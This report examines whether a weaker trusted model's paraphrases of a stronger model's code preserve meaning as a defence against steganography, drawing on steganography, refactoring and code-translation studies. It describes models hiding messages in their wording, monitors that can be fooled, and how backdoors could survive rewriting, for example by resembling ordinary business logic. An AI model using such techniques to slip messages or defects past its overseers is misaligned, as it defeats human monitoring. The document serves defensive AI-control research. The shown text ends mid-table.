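# Fidelity failures when a weaker trusted model paraphrases code and technical text

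## The rewriting step and what it must preserve

In AI oversight, paraphrasing means having one language model reword another model's output before anyone decides whether that output is safe. The source model, a stronger system that its operators do not fully trust, writes code, a plan or a technical explanation. The rewriter, a weaker model that the operators do trust, puts the same content into different words. The monitor, another model or a person, then reads and judges the reworded version.

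The rewriting step is meant to destroy signals in the wording without changing the meaning, but it can change the meaning too. The rewriter can fix a bug, introduce a new one, or hide an existing one. Very few studies have tested this exact setup on code, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks: refactoring (restructuring a program without changing what it does), translation between programming languages, decompilation (recovering readable code from a compiled program), summarization, and document editing.

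### Why reword an output at all

Most sentences can be phrased in several equally good ways, and the choice among them can hide a message from an ordinary reader, a technique called steganography. *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes a small demonstration in which GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained to agree with a user's politics. The model could infer those politics only by first working out which US election a short biography referred to. Roger and Greenblatt paired each of 18 possible elections with a bland opening line and trained the model to start its reply with the matching line. The line looked like filler to a human reader but served as a note for the rest of the answer. The model matched the user's views about 80% of the time, against 54% when it answered with no intermediate step. However, Roger and Greenblatt had deliberately trained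 the model to use this code, and two of their six training runs failed to teach it. They also thought it unlikely that models of the day did anything similar on ordinary maths and logic problems.

Wording can also reveal who wrote a text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of unlabelled answers, one of which was the judge's own. When the judge's own answer was the worse one, recognizing it correlated with preferring it (r = 0.63). Replacing two words in that answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference, most of all in the stronger models. The experimenters could not tell which words had changed when they looked at the altered answers. So a monitor from the same model family as the source model could plausibly judge that model's prose more leniently, for reasons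 the people overseeing it could not see.

Rewording also has limits as a way to reduce a judge's bias. When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival answer so that both answers had the same style, the bias grew. Once the styles matched, the judge favoured whichever answer it agreed with.

### The 2023 proposal

Roger and Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, proposed paraphrasing as a defence and a way to measure how well it works. In their test, an encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrases the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string from the paraphrase. GPT-4 then judges the original and paraphrased answers against a reference answer. Most of the encoders also used GPT-4, so in those runs a weaker model was paraphrasing a stronger model's text.

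They estimated the hidden capacity *C* from the length of the message in bits, *n*, and the fraction of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly, *f*:

$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1), \qquad H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

Here *H(f)* is the uncertainty, never more than one bit, about whether a given message got through. For long messages, *C* is close to *fn*. Paraphrasing almost always brought *C* below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This result assumes that the rewriter sees the question as well as the answer, and that an evaluator penalizes odd-looking answers. *C* is also an average, so it can be low even if a whole message occasionally gets through. By the formula, a 30-bit message that gets through whole one time in twenty counts as about 1.2 bits per answer.

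How much paraphrasing reduced quality depended on the material. On AlpacaEval, a set of mostly open-ended instructions, it lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers by 8%. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage.

The maths result is weaker evidence of fidelity than it looks. Roger and Greenblatt scored only how good the working appeared to the judge and ignored whether the final answer was right, because they considered a final answer too easy to paraphrase. Yet their appendix includes a case where the paraphrase changed the final answer. One model's answer to a card problem multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrase gave 1/208, the correct product. (Both answers to the problem are wrong, since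 a deck holds four kings.) GPT-3.5-Turbo had been told to keep all the relevant information, but someone who read only its paraphrase would not learn that the original contained an arithmetic error.

### Why the rewriter is the weaker model

A paraphraser that could read a hidden message could also pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt therefore wanted one too weak to decode the message and preserve it, and this weakness is the basis for trusting it. They expected the added cost to be modest because rewording an answer is often easier than producing it. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output raised the inference cost by 5%, but it increased the waiting time by about 50%.

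Trust in the rewriter has to cover more than its decoding ability, because a rewriter can pass on its own preferences through text that passes a fidelity check. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only the paraphrases that a judge model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness. A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on these paraphrases, named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases.

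The finding is narrow because only two of five animals showed a strong effect, the two models were the same, and the receiving model had to train on the paraphrases, whereas a monitor usually just reads them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) traces the wider phenomenon to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Gisler and colleagues used that service, so their result could have the same cause.

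A weaker model may also not understand what it is rewriting. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two adjacent function calls in code. The order of the calls might carry a hidden bit, but only someone who knows the codebase well can tell whether swapping them is safe. A rewriter without that knowledge can keep the order and possibly preserve the signal, or swap the calls and possibly break the program. Their experiments included no code, and they warned that code and scientific papers might be harder to paraphrase.

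Operators use a strong source model for work that weaker models do badly, so the fidelity of a weaker model's paraphrase is most doubtful on that work. Roger and Greenblatt noted that paraphrasing could lose too much quality if the gap widens between the best model in production and the best model that cannot do steganography.

Later work has mostly used a narrower gap between the two models. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a follow-up that Anthropic published in 2025, Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A base model trained on the paraphrases did almost as well on maths problems as one trained on the originals, which is encouraging for a rewriter about one generation behind. But the originals had all reached correct answers, so the experiment could not show what a rewriter does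 with a mistake. It also measured the trained model's scores without checking each paraphrase against its source. Roger had also tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but gave up because he could hardly get it to paraphrase long text.

That experiment used paraphrasing to test whether a model hides reasoning, since a drop in performance after rewording may mean that the original wording carried hidden reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) object in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that performance could also drop for other reasons, such as the paraphraser deleting legitimate steps. The objection applies equally to oversight, where an operator cannot tell whether a drop comes from losing a hidden signal or losing legitimate content unless somebody has checked the paraphraser's fidelity separately.

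### What counts as the same program

Software engineers have needed a definition of faithful rewriting for decades, because refactoring depends on one. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) traces the standard version to William Opdyke: the same inputs must give the same outputs before and after the change. Written out, with *P* for the original program, *R* for the rewrite, *D* for the set of permitted inputs and *O* for everything an outsider can observe, the rewrite is faithful when

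$$O(P, x) = O(R, x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

Everything then depends on what goes into *O* and *D*. *O* should include return values, printed output, crashes, and lasting changes of state, such as a file written or a database row deleted. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) gives a Java example in which the original program reads the first element of an array only if a condition holds. A rule-based refactoring tool, with no language model involved, moved that read into the arguments of a new function. Java evaluates arguments before it enters the function, so the program now reads the element every time, and on an empty array it crashes where it used to print "ok". The program was only about a dozen lines long, but even experienced developers of the tool could not follow the problem from the initial bug report.

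It is harder to say whether a rewrite must preserve timing. A rewrite that runs 10% slower is the same program for nearly every purpose. But if a rewritten password check now stops at the first wrong character, an attacker who measures response times can guess the password one character at a time. It makes sense to count timing as observable wherever a secret or a deadline depends on it, and to say so before comparing the two versions.

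The set *D* needs the same care. Two versions that behave differently only on inputs no caller can supply are equivalent in practice, but in security code the attacker supplies the inputs, so *D* has to include unusual ones. Researchers rarely check equivalence across all of *D*. When Mahbub and Feng restyled programs written by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, they accepted a rewrite if it matched the original on the test cases that came with each problem. That filter is reasonable for small exercises but falls well short of the definition.

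### What counts as the same text

Prose can't be run on test inputs the way code can, so a rewrite of it is faithful only if it makes the same claims, under the same conditions, with the same quantities and the same degree of certainty. For example, rewriting "the function is safe if the caller has already cleaned the path" as "the function is safe" drops the condition.

A model can change quantities when paraphrasing even if it is told to preserve them. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) instructed a model to keep every number while paraphrasing test questions, then compared the numbers in 400 paraphrases with those in the originals. Thirteen sets, or 3.25%, did not match. This check would miss some errors, such as changing "at least 40" to "at most 40". The paper also reports a paraphrase that did part of the calculation. The question described someone with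 five pen pals who stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". The arithmetic is correct, but a monitor checking the source's reasoning would find that step already done.

The degree of certainty is easier to lose, because expressions of doubt look like padding. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a model's reasoning suppresses these expressions, and that models continuing from the paraphrased text reason more briefly and less accurately. In one sample from *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarks that it was probably making the problem too complicated. The paraphrase changes this to "This is wrong," which claims an error although the working up to that point was sound.

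Some proposals deliberately sacrifice some fidelity. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses requiring models to perform equally well when a paraphraser rewords their reasoning at every step, and allows a strong paraphraser to replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. This would remove a good place to hide information, but it risks destroying a number somebody needed.

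### One path check, three rewrites

A single line of code shows how these failures look in practice. Suppose a file server should hand out only files inside the directory `/srv/data`, and the source model writes this test in Python:

`path.startswith("/srv/data")`

The test compares characters and ignores directory boundaries, so it correctly accepts `/srv/data/a.csv` but also accepts `/srv/database/x`, which is in a different directory whose name begins the same way. OSV's *GHSA-5789-5fc7-67v3* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records this mistake in Jupyter Server, a program for running shared data-science notebooks, and rates it high in severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-35397* reports that a user with a directory named `user1` could access the directories of `user10` through `user19`.

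The table compares the original with two possible rewrites.

| Requested path | Original: `path.startswith("/srv/data")` | Slash added: `path.startswith("/srv/data/")` | Substring test: `"/srv/data" in path` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/data/a.csv` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `/srv/database/x` | accepts, wrongly | rejects | accepts, wrongly |
| `/backup/srv/data/x` | rejects | rejects | accepts, wrongly |
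| `/srv/data` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `/srv/data/../../etc/passwd` | accepts, wrongly | accepts, wrongly | accepts, wrongly |

Adding the slash is a silent repair, in which the rewrite removes a defect and nobody reports it. (A defect here is any bug, vulnerability or backdoor, accidental or planted.) Most programmers would welcome the change, but it fails the definition of fidelity because the two versions handle `/srv/database/x` differently. The monitor now sees a check without that hole, but if the operators then run the original, the hole is still there. The slash also makes the server refuse a request for `/srv/data` itself. It doesn't change the result in the last row, where the request still reaches the system's password file because `..` in a path means "go up one directory". *CVE-2026-5422* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists both faults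 for Jupyter Server: the missing separator, and a second function that fails to strip `..` from the path.

The substring test has an introduced defect, meaning a defect that is absent from the original. The test reads almost like a plain-English version of the original, but it accepts any path that contains `/srv/data` anywhere, including the path to a backup of another machine's files.

A third rewrite has no column in the table:

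`is_inside(path, DATA_DIR)`

If the rewriter does not show the body of `is_inside`, nobody reading the rewrite can tell whether it compares directories properly or contains the old prefix test. This is an obscured defect, meaning that the original still has the flaw but the rewrite omits it, abstracts it away or describes it as correct behaviour. The monitor can judge the helper only by its name, which describes what the check was supposed to do.

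## How a rewrite silently repairs a defect

A rewriter can remove a defect without looking for one, because of the way language models produce text. The model doesn't edit the original program. It writes a new one from the beginning, one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word or a bracket). At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the original program *P* and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole rewrite *R*, made of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, is the product of these:

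$$\Pr(R \mid P) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(r_i \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

A model learns its token probabilities from training, and most of the code it trains on works. The working form of a common line is therefore usually the likely one, and a bug is often a token the model would not have predicted. To reproduce the bug, the model has to copy that token from the original instead of writing the one it would normally predict. If it writes the predicted token, the defect disappears. The model can do this without recognizing a mistake, so it may have nothing to report.

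### One token in the path check

Suppose a rewriter has reached the path check and has written `path.startswith("/srv/data`. It can now close the string, as the original does, or add the missing slash first. Ignore every other option, and suppose that with no original in view the model would add the slash 80% of the time. Seeing the original pushes it towards copying. If that push multiplies the odds of copying by 200, then

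$$\frac{\Pr(\text{slash})}{\Pr(\text{no slash})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{50}$$

and the rewriter repairs the check about 2% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real models need not combine the two influences so neatly. The table varies them.

| What the rewriter works from | Push towards copying | Chance of a slash if habit favours it 4 to 1 | Chance of a slash if habit favours the bug 4 to 1 |
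|---|---|---|---|
| The original, to be followed closely | × 200 | 2% | 0.1% |
| The original, to be reworded freely | × 20 | 17% | 1% |
| Only an English description of the check | × 1 | 80% | 20% |

The last column matters because real programmers omit the slash by mistake, as the Jupyter Server entries show. If the training data contains the faulty version more often than the correct one, the model's habit of writing the more common version preserves the bug.

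Following the original closely keeps repairs rare, but it also keeps more of the wording, which the operators wanted to remove. The percentages assume that the rewriter picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability. Temperature controls this randomness, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely token, so 2% and 17% become 0% and 80% becomes 100%.

Small chances add up over a long file. If each line independently has a chance *p* of coming out with different behaviour, a file of *n* lines contains at least one such change with probability

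$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each line independently has a 0.5% chance of being changed, a 400-line rewrite has an 87% chance of containing at least one change, and contains two on average. At 0.1% per line, the chance is still 33%. Real changes probably cluster in difficult passages, so independence is a simplification. Even so, a long rewrite can easily contain a change somewhere, although any particular defect most likely survives.

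### Buggy lines are less probable

The claim that bugs are improbable code predates large language models. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten open-source Java projects. They used a much simpler model, which predicts each token from the few tokens around it, and trained it on the other files of the same project. They scored each line by its entropy, the average improbability of its tokens in bits:

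$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \Pr(t_i \mid \text{context})$$

One extra bit of entropy means a token is half as likely. In fixes that replaced no more than two lines, the buggy lines had about 1.7 bits more entropy than other lines, so a typical token in them was roughly a third as likely. Fixing the bug lowered the entropy by about 1.6 bits. For example, in the networking library Netty, a programmer had called `setSuccess` instead of `trySuccess`. The same file already used `trySuccess` three times, and the correction cut the line's entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

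The pattern holds on average, with many exceptions. When Ray and colleagues included fixes of up to 30 lines, the entropy gap between buggy and other lines shrank to about 0.8 bits. They also describe a bug in which a programmer copied a statement about `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line looked ordinary because the project already contained it, and fixing it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits. A rewriter guided by these probabilities would tend to leave the bug in place.

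### Repair without a request

A difference in probability doesn't show that a rewrite will remove bugs. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They had a model translate a faulty Java function into English or another programming language and then translate it back into Java. In the GPT prompts, they asked only for a description of the function and then for code matching that description, without mentioning a bug. They hypothesized a "regression toward the mean", in which each translation replaces rare, faulty code with something more common and usually correct.

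They tried nine models, from PLBART (140 million parameters) to GPT-4. Every function contained a single bug in one place. The table shows how many bugs the models repaired by translating the code into English and back.

| Benchmark | Contents | Bugs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java | short exercises with inserted bugs | 164 | 84 | 100 |
| QuixBugs | classic algorithms | 40 | 30 | 27 |
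| Defects4J v1.2 | real open-source projects | 130 | 14 | 17 |
| Defects4J v2.0 | real open-source projects | 89 | 2 | 7 |

Here a repair means the function passed all its tests. The researchers also checked the HumanEval-Java results by hand and judged 97 of GPT-4's 100 repairs correct. Across all four benchmarks, the round trip fixed 46 bugs that models specially trained for repair had missed.

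These counts overstate how often a single rewrite would repair a bug, because Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues generated ten candidates per bug and counted a success if any of them passed. The runs at temperature zero are probably a better guide, since the ten candidates are then nearly identical. In those runs, GPT-3.5 repaired 39 of the 164 HumanEval-Java bugs (24%) and GPT-4o-mini repaired 57 (35%). Which bugs were repaired also varied from run to run. StarCoderBase, an open model, fixed 52 of the 164 in at least one of ten runs but only 16 in every run, so an operator who has seen a rewriter preserve a bug once can't count on it to do so again.

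The study can't measure how much correct code a round trip damages, because every function that went in was faulty. The closest evidence is that most of the failed candidates passed fewer than a tenth of their tests. This is only a hint that the models also broke working code, since a single bug can cause that many failures. The change is clearer in some functions that checked only round brackets. The English description widened the check to several kinds of bracket, and the regenerated code implemented the wider check.

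Translating code through another programming language repaired at most five of the 164 exercises on average. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues attribute this to literal translation, which keeps variable names and logical bugs. That explanation fits the table for the path check, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the route from that of model size, since the GPT models went only through English. CodeT5, a small model that took both routes, repaired one exercise through C# and four through English.

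Among the open models on the English route, larger ones repaired more bugs (r = 0.77), so a weaker rewriter should repair fewer. But an operator choosing a weak, trusted rewriter in 2026 could easily pick one that writes better code than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

### Correcting a line or writing a new function

Regression toward the mean may not explain all of these repairs. When the model translated the English description back into Java, it also received the function's original name. In one exercise, the function was called `largest_prime_factor` and had a faulty loop condition. StarCoderBase described it in one sentence as a method that returns the largest prime factor of its input, which was what the programmer had intended but not what the code did. The model then wrote a working function from that description. The description had already left out the bug before the model began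 writing Java, so there was no faulty token to replace with a likelier one.

*Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities* offers some support for both explanations. The bugs that models repaired most often were in textbook tasks, such as finding a greatest common divisor. A model has seen many correct versions of these, which helps with both correcting a line and rewriting the code from scratch. The low counts on Defects4J are also consistent with both explanations, because a function from a real project has no textbook version.

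More recent work suggests that models often start over even when asked for a small correction. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) reports that models asked to fix a bug tend to change unrelated code. The smaller models it tested were also better at writing a solution from scratch than at fixing a faulty one. Of two prompting methods, the one that kept more of the programmer's structure solved fewer problems. So an operator who sees that a rewrite has removed a bug can't assume that the rest of the function is unchanged.

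*Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (Luo, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes LANTERN, a system that deliberately uses translation to repair code. When a model fails to fix a bug, LANTERN translates the program into a language where the model may do better, prompts it to fix the bug there, and translates the result back. On a benchmark of 5,068 bugs in 11 languages, this improved the repair of Rust programs by 22.09%, counting a bug as fixed if any of ten attempts succeeded.

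LANTERN asks the model for a repair, so its results are weak evidence of how often silent repair happens. In one of its examples, translation preserved the defect. A Python program ran too slowly because it checked every number in a range, and the C++ translation also checked every number. The model found a faster method only in the separate repair step. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to translation and not just to the extra attempts, so changing the language may make a fix easier to find without producing one by itself.

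### Copying that turns into correction

Copying, unlike translation, doesn't require a model to change the text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a 2026 paper by Lee, Ak and colleagues, tests how faithfully models copy. The researchers changed about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents in English, Chinese and Korean, printed them as page images, and had 15 systems transcribe them. Some were vision-language models, which read images using a language model, and two were traditional text-recognition programs. A vision-language model will often correct "prbolem" to "problem" instead of copying it as written.

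Lee and colleagues sorted each system's mistakes on scrambled words in English pages. The two traditional programs never restored the original word. Among the vision-language models, restorations ranged from none of the mistakes (Gemini-3-Flash) to 59% of them (olmOCR-2-7B). The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but its categories cover only errors, which were uncommon. olmOCR-2-7B got 4.8% of scrambled words wrong, so it restored about 3% of all scrambled words.

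Asked to read a single highlighted word, Qwen3-VL-4B restored the original in 4.9% of cases when the letters were scrambled, and never when random letters replaced them. It restored up to 10% of short scrambled words but none with eight letters or more. Almost all restorations happened when the model's internal representation of the damaged word stayed close to that of the correct one. If the same holds for code, a rewriter is most likely to "correct" a line that differs only slightly from a familiar one, as subtle bugs often do.

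The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. Lee and colleagues tested this, in English only, on two models with four billion parameters each, warning them that the page might contain typos and telling them to transcribe everything exactly. The instruction cut the errors caused by damage to the text by roughly 30 to 50%. Scrambling the text added 2.04 percentage points to Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate without the instruction and 1.07 with it. But the instruction also raised that model's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%, so its total error rate on scrambled pages fell by only about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. Switching on the models' reasoning mode made little further difference.

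This evidence applies only indirectly to code, because Lee and colleagues didn't test any and a rewriter that receives a program as text has the exact characters, not an image it could misread. Still, an instruction such as "preserve all bugs" probably reduces silent repair without eliminating it, and may somewhat reduce accuracy elsewhere.

### When models carry the bug forward

Models don't always repair the defects in code they are given. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, asked models to complete programs, given a description of the task and the first part of the code. In one set of 1,896 problems, they reversed a single operator in that first part, such as changing a plus to a minus. CodeGen-2B's programs passed their tests 54.9% of the time when the first part was correct but 3.1% when it contained the reversed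 operator, which was lower than the 9.3% the model reached with no code to start from.

The test is harder than paraphrasing because the model could not change the faulty line. It could sometimes have compensated later in the program, but it rarely did. The models in the study date from 2022 and 2023 and have at most 16 billion parameters, so a newer rewriter might do better.

Dinh and colleagues also used the models' own probabilities to find the bug. They looked for the line containing tokens much less likely than the model's first choice, had a second model rewrite that line, and then let the first model finish the program. When the bug was a reversed operator, this raised CodeGen-2B's pass rate from 3.1% to 24.9%, so the model had often assigned the bug a low probability and continued from it anyway. On bugs from real programming-contest submissions, the pass rate rose only from 4.3%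 to 7.2%, and discarding the faulty code did better, at 8.6%. People's real mistakes seem to stand out less to the model than reversed operators do.

Models also copy faulty code when asked to repair it. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) studies small models for fixing Java code, and in eight of ten randomly chosen cases the model returned the faulty code unchanged. In one of them, the program called a method on `VAR_1` when it should have used `VAR_2`. With names like these, neither version looks more familiar, so a tendency to write familiar code would not favour the correction. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the paper presents them only as illustrations.

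### Which defects are likely to disappear

On this evidence, a rewriter is most likely to repair a defect that differs only slightly from something it has seen many times. Such defects include wrong method calls, reversed operators and missing checks. Ray and colleagues describe a bug in the search library Lucene, where the code created a directory without checking whether that had succeeded. Adding the usual check cut the line's entropy from 9.21 bits to 5.34. Many security flaws are missing checks, so a rewriter could remove some of the defects that a monitor most needs to detect.

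A defect is more likely to survive a rewrite if recognizing it requires knowledge of the project. If a shop allows refunds for 14 days and the code says 30, both numbers look ordinary, and only someone who has read the shop's policy knows that the code is wrong. Copy-and-paste mistakes and common errors should also survive, because they look normal. To help a backdoor survive, an attacker could make it resemble ordinary business logic, though none of these studies tested planted defects.

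The same tendency affects correct code that looks unusual. Ray and colleagues' model assigned high entropy to a correct logging statement only because the project had never used one like it. A strong source model working on a hard problem may write many such lines, and a weaker rewriter cannot reliably tell them from mistakes.

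## How a rewrite introduces new defects

A rewriter can introduce a defect by "correcting" a line that was unusual but right, misreading a condition, deleting a check that looks redundant, or calling a function that doesn't exist. Studies of refactoring, which must also preserve behaviour, give the best estimates of how often this happens.

### How often rewrites change behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to rewrite Python code and compared each rewrite with its original. They used the reference solutions from three standard coding benchmarks: 164 short functions from HumanEval, 100 from MBPP and 100 complete programs from APPS. One prompt asked for a faster version and the other for a simpler one, and both told the model to return the code unchanged if it couldn't make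 the change safely. The models produced 4,368 rewrites in total.

Dristi and Dwyer compared the versions using a form of differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing what they do. A fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, produced 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. The researchers counted a rewrite as changed if it differed from the original on even one input. They left out 830 rewrites that failed to compile or ran for too long. Of the remaining 3,538 rewrites, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original.

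The table shows the share of each model's rewrites that changed behaviour.

| Model | Parameters | All rewrites | HumanEval functions, simplified | APPS programs, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 18.6% | 8.5% | 20.2% |
| Olmo-3 | 32 billion | 21.7% | 18.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 22.0% | 13.2% | 30.1% |
| CodeLlama | 13 billion | 26.2% | 33.3% | 26.6% |
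| StarChat2 | 15 billion | 34.2% | 26.2% | 45.5% |
| Codestral | 22 billion | 35.1% | 23.8% | 40.4% |

Rewrites changed the behaviour of complete programs more often than that of short functions. Across all models, 22% of rewrites changed behaviour on HumanEval, 25% on MBPP and 32% on APPS. The overall rate was almost the same for the two prompts, about 26%, even though simplifying code sounds safer and is closer to paraphrasing. Only GPT-4o and Codestral changed behaviour less often when simplifying on all three benchmarks.

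A rewrite that changes a program's behaviour could have fixed a mistake in the reference solution instead of adding a defect. Most of the changes were probably harmful, though, because 78% of the behaviour-changing rewrites failed at least one of the benchmark's own tests. The other 202 (21.65%) passed them all. The APPS and MBPP tests each missed about 22% of the behaviour-changing rewrites, even though APPS has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same parts of the program.

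By these counts, if every equivalent rewrite passes the tests, about 7% of the rewrites that pass still behave differently from the original. That is much lower than 26%, but high for a step that operators might apply to thousands of outputs.

### Whether weaker models do more damage

Model size does not reliably predict fidelity in these results. Codestral, with 22 billion parameters, changed behaviour more often than CodeLlama, with 13 billion. Coding ability seems to matter more, since the three models with the strongest reputations for coding (GPT-4o, Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5-Coder) changed behaviour least often.

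Dristi and Dwyer found that when asked to speed up APPS programs, CodeLlama changed the programs' behaviour in 16% of cases and GPT-4o in 29%. The comparison is rough, because a model that returned the original unchanged counted as faithful, and they don't report how often each model did so. CodeLlama may have attempted less, or more of its failures may have dropped out of the sample because they didn't compile. In paraphrasing, returning the original is also a failure, since any hidden signal survives. The study also doesn't test a weak model on a strong model's work, as the originals were benchmark solutions to fairly easy problems.

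*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) excluded unchanged code by counting only outputs in which a detection tool found a refactoring. Four models refactored methods taken, along with their tests, from ten open-source Java projects. The median share of refactorings that compiled and passed their tests was 80.8% for GPT-4o, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet, 73.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 66.1% for StarCoder2. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no measurable difference.

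StarCoder2 was the weakest model here, but part of its deficit may come from the study's design. The researchers chose projects that were absent from StarCoder2's training data, and they couldn't check whether the closed models had been trained on the same code. The failure rates also include code that didn't compile, so they aren't comparable with Dristi and Dwyer's.

*Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a weaker and a stronger model. It tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on 53 pieces of code that developers had once refactored in two Java projects, running each of five prompts five times. DeepSeek-V3 did better on textbook examples, succeeding 90% of the time when given only the name of the refactoring, compared with 54% for GPT-4o-mini. On the real projects, only 38% to 51% of the outputs compiled, depending on the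 model and prompt.

With four of the prompts, GPT-4o-mini's compiled code broke between 0.17 and 0.81 additional tests on average, while DeepSeek-V3's broke none. Nearly all of these failures came from turning nested conditions into a series of early exits, where GPT-4o-mini broke an average of 3.4 tests and DeepSeek-V3 broke 0.03. Neither model broke any tests when it gave an expression its own variable or split one variable into two. The weaker model therefore seems to handle small local edits well but make mistakes when it has to rearrange logic.

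The fifth prompt was the closest to a paraphrasing instruction, because it asked for more readable code with the same behaviour and named no particular refactoring. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on it than DeepSeek-V3, with 0.004 additional failures against 0.06. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues suspect that some of these outputs contained only minimal changes, such as renamed variables. There are so few examples, and so much of the difference comes from one kind of change, that the result is only tentative evidence that weaker rewriters do more damage.

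Rates from other studies are hard to combine with these. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* and found that they used "accuracy" to mean different things. One of the highest figures in the review is a 95.68% success rate on Python programs from Shirafuji and colleagues, who judged correctness by tests. Dristi and Dwyer found that tests miss about a fifth of the changes in behaviour.

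### The errors rewriters make

Most of these errors fit in a single line. The examples below are invented. The second is in Java, and the rest are in Python.

| Error | Original | Rewrite | When the difference appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary condition | `if age >= 18:` | `if age > 18:` | At exactly 18, the rewrite refuses |
| Integer overflow | `long t = (long) a * b;` | `long t = a * b;` | If `a` and `b` are both 50,000, the rewrite gives −1,794,967,296 |
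| Evaluation order | `if user and user.active:` | `if user.active and user:` | With no user, the rewrite crashes |
| Exception handling | `except Expired: reject()` | `except Expired: pass` | With an expired login, the rewrite carries on |
| Invented symbol | `total = add_tax(net)` | `total = apply_tax(net)` | Always, because nobody defined `apply_tax` |
| Dropped validation | `if n < 0: raise ValueError` | line deleted | With −1, the rewrite carries on |

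In the overflow example, removing `(long)` can cause an error because the cast makes Java multiply using a larger type than its ordinary integers, which stop at 2,147,483,647. The cast looks redundant because the result is already a `long`. Python's integers grow as needed, so this error would rarely appear in a study of ordinary Python code.

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023), an early catalogue of such mistakes, tested seven models on translating programs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Eight people spent about 630 hours labelling 1,748 bugs in GPT-4's failed translations, which they sorted into 15 categories. About a quarter (24.3%) broke a rule of the new language, such as Go's ban on unused imports. A paraphrase within one language would mostly avoid these bugs.

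Other kinds of bugs can occur in any rewrite. Wrong loops and conditions made up 2.6% of the bugs, missing definitions 2.4%, deleted logic 3.3% and added logic 3.4%. In one case, GPT-4 replaced a Java loop with a Python list slice that left out the last element. In another, the original initialized a variable called `max` to −1, and the translation set it to the largest number in a list.

Translation also introduces errors when operators look alike but behave differently. Python's `//` rounds down, so `-7 // 2` gives −4, while Java's `/` on integers drops the fraction, so `-7 / 2` gives −3. Pan and colleagues suggest calling `Math.floor()` on the result, but that wouldn't help with integers because Java has already dropped the fraction. Paraphrasing code by translating it through a second language can introduce the same errors.

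For refactoring within one language, Cordeiro and colleagues classified 300 failures by hand.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood context or invented code | 24.3% |
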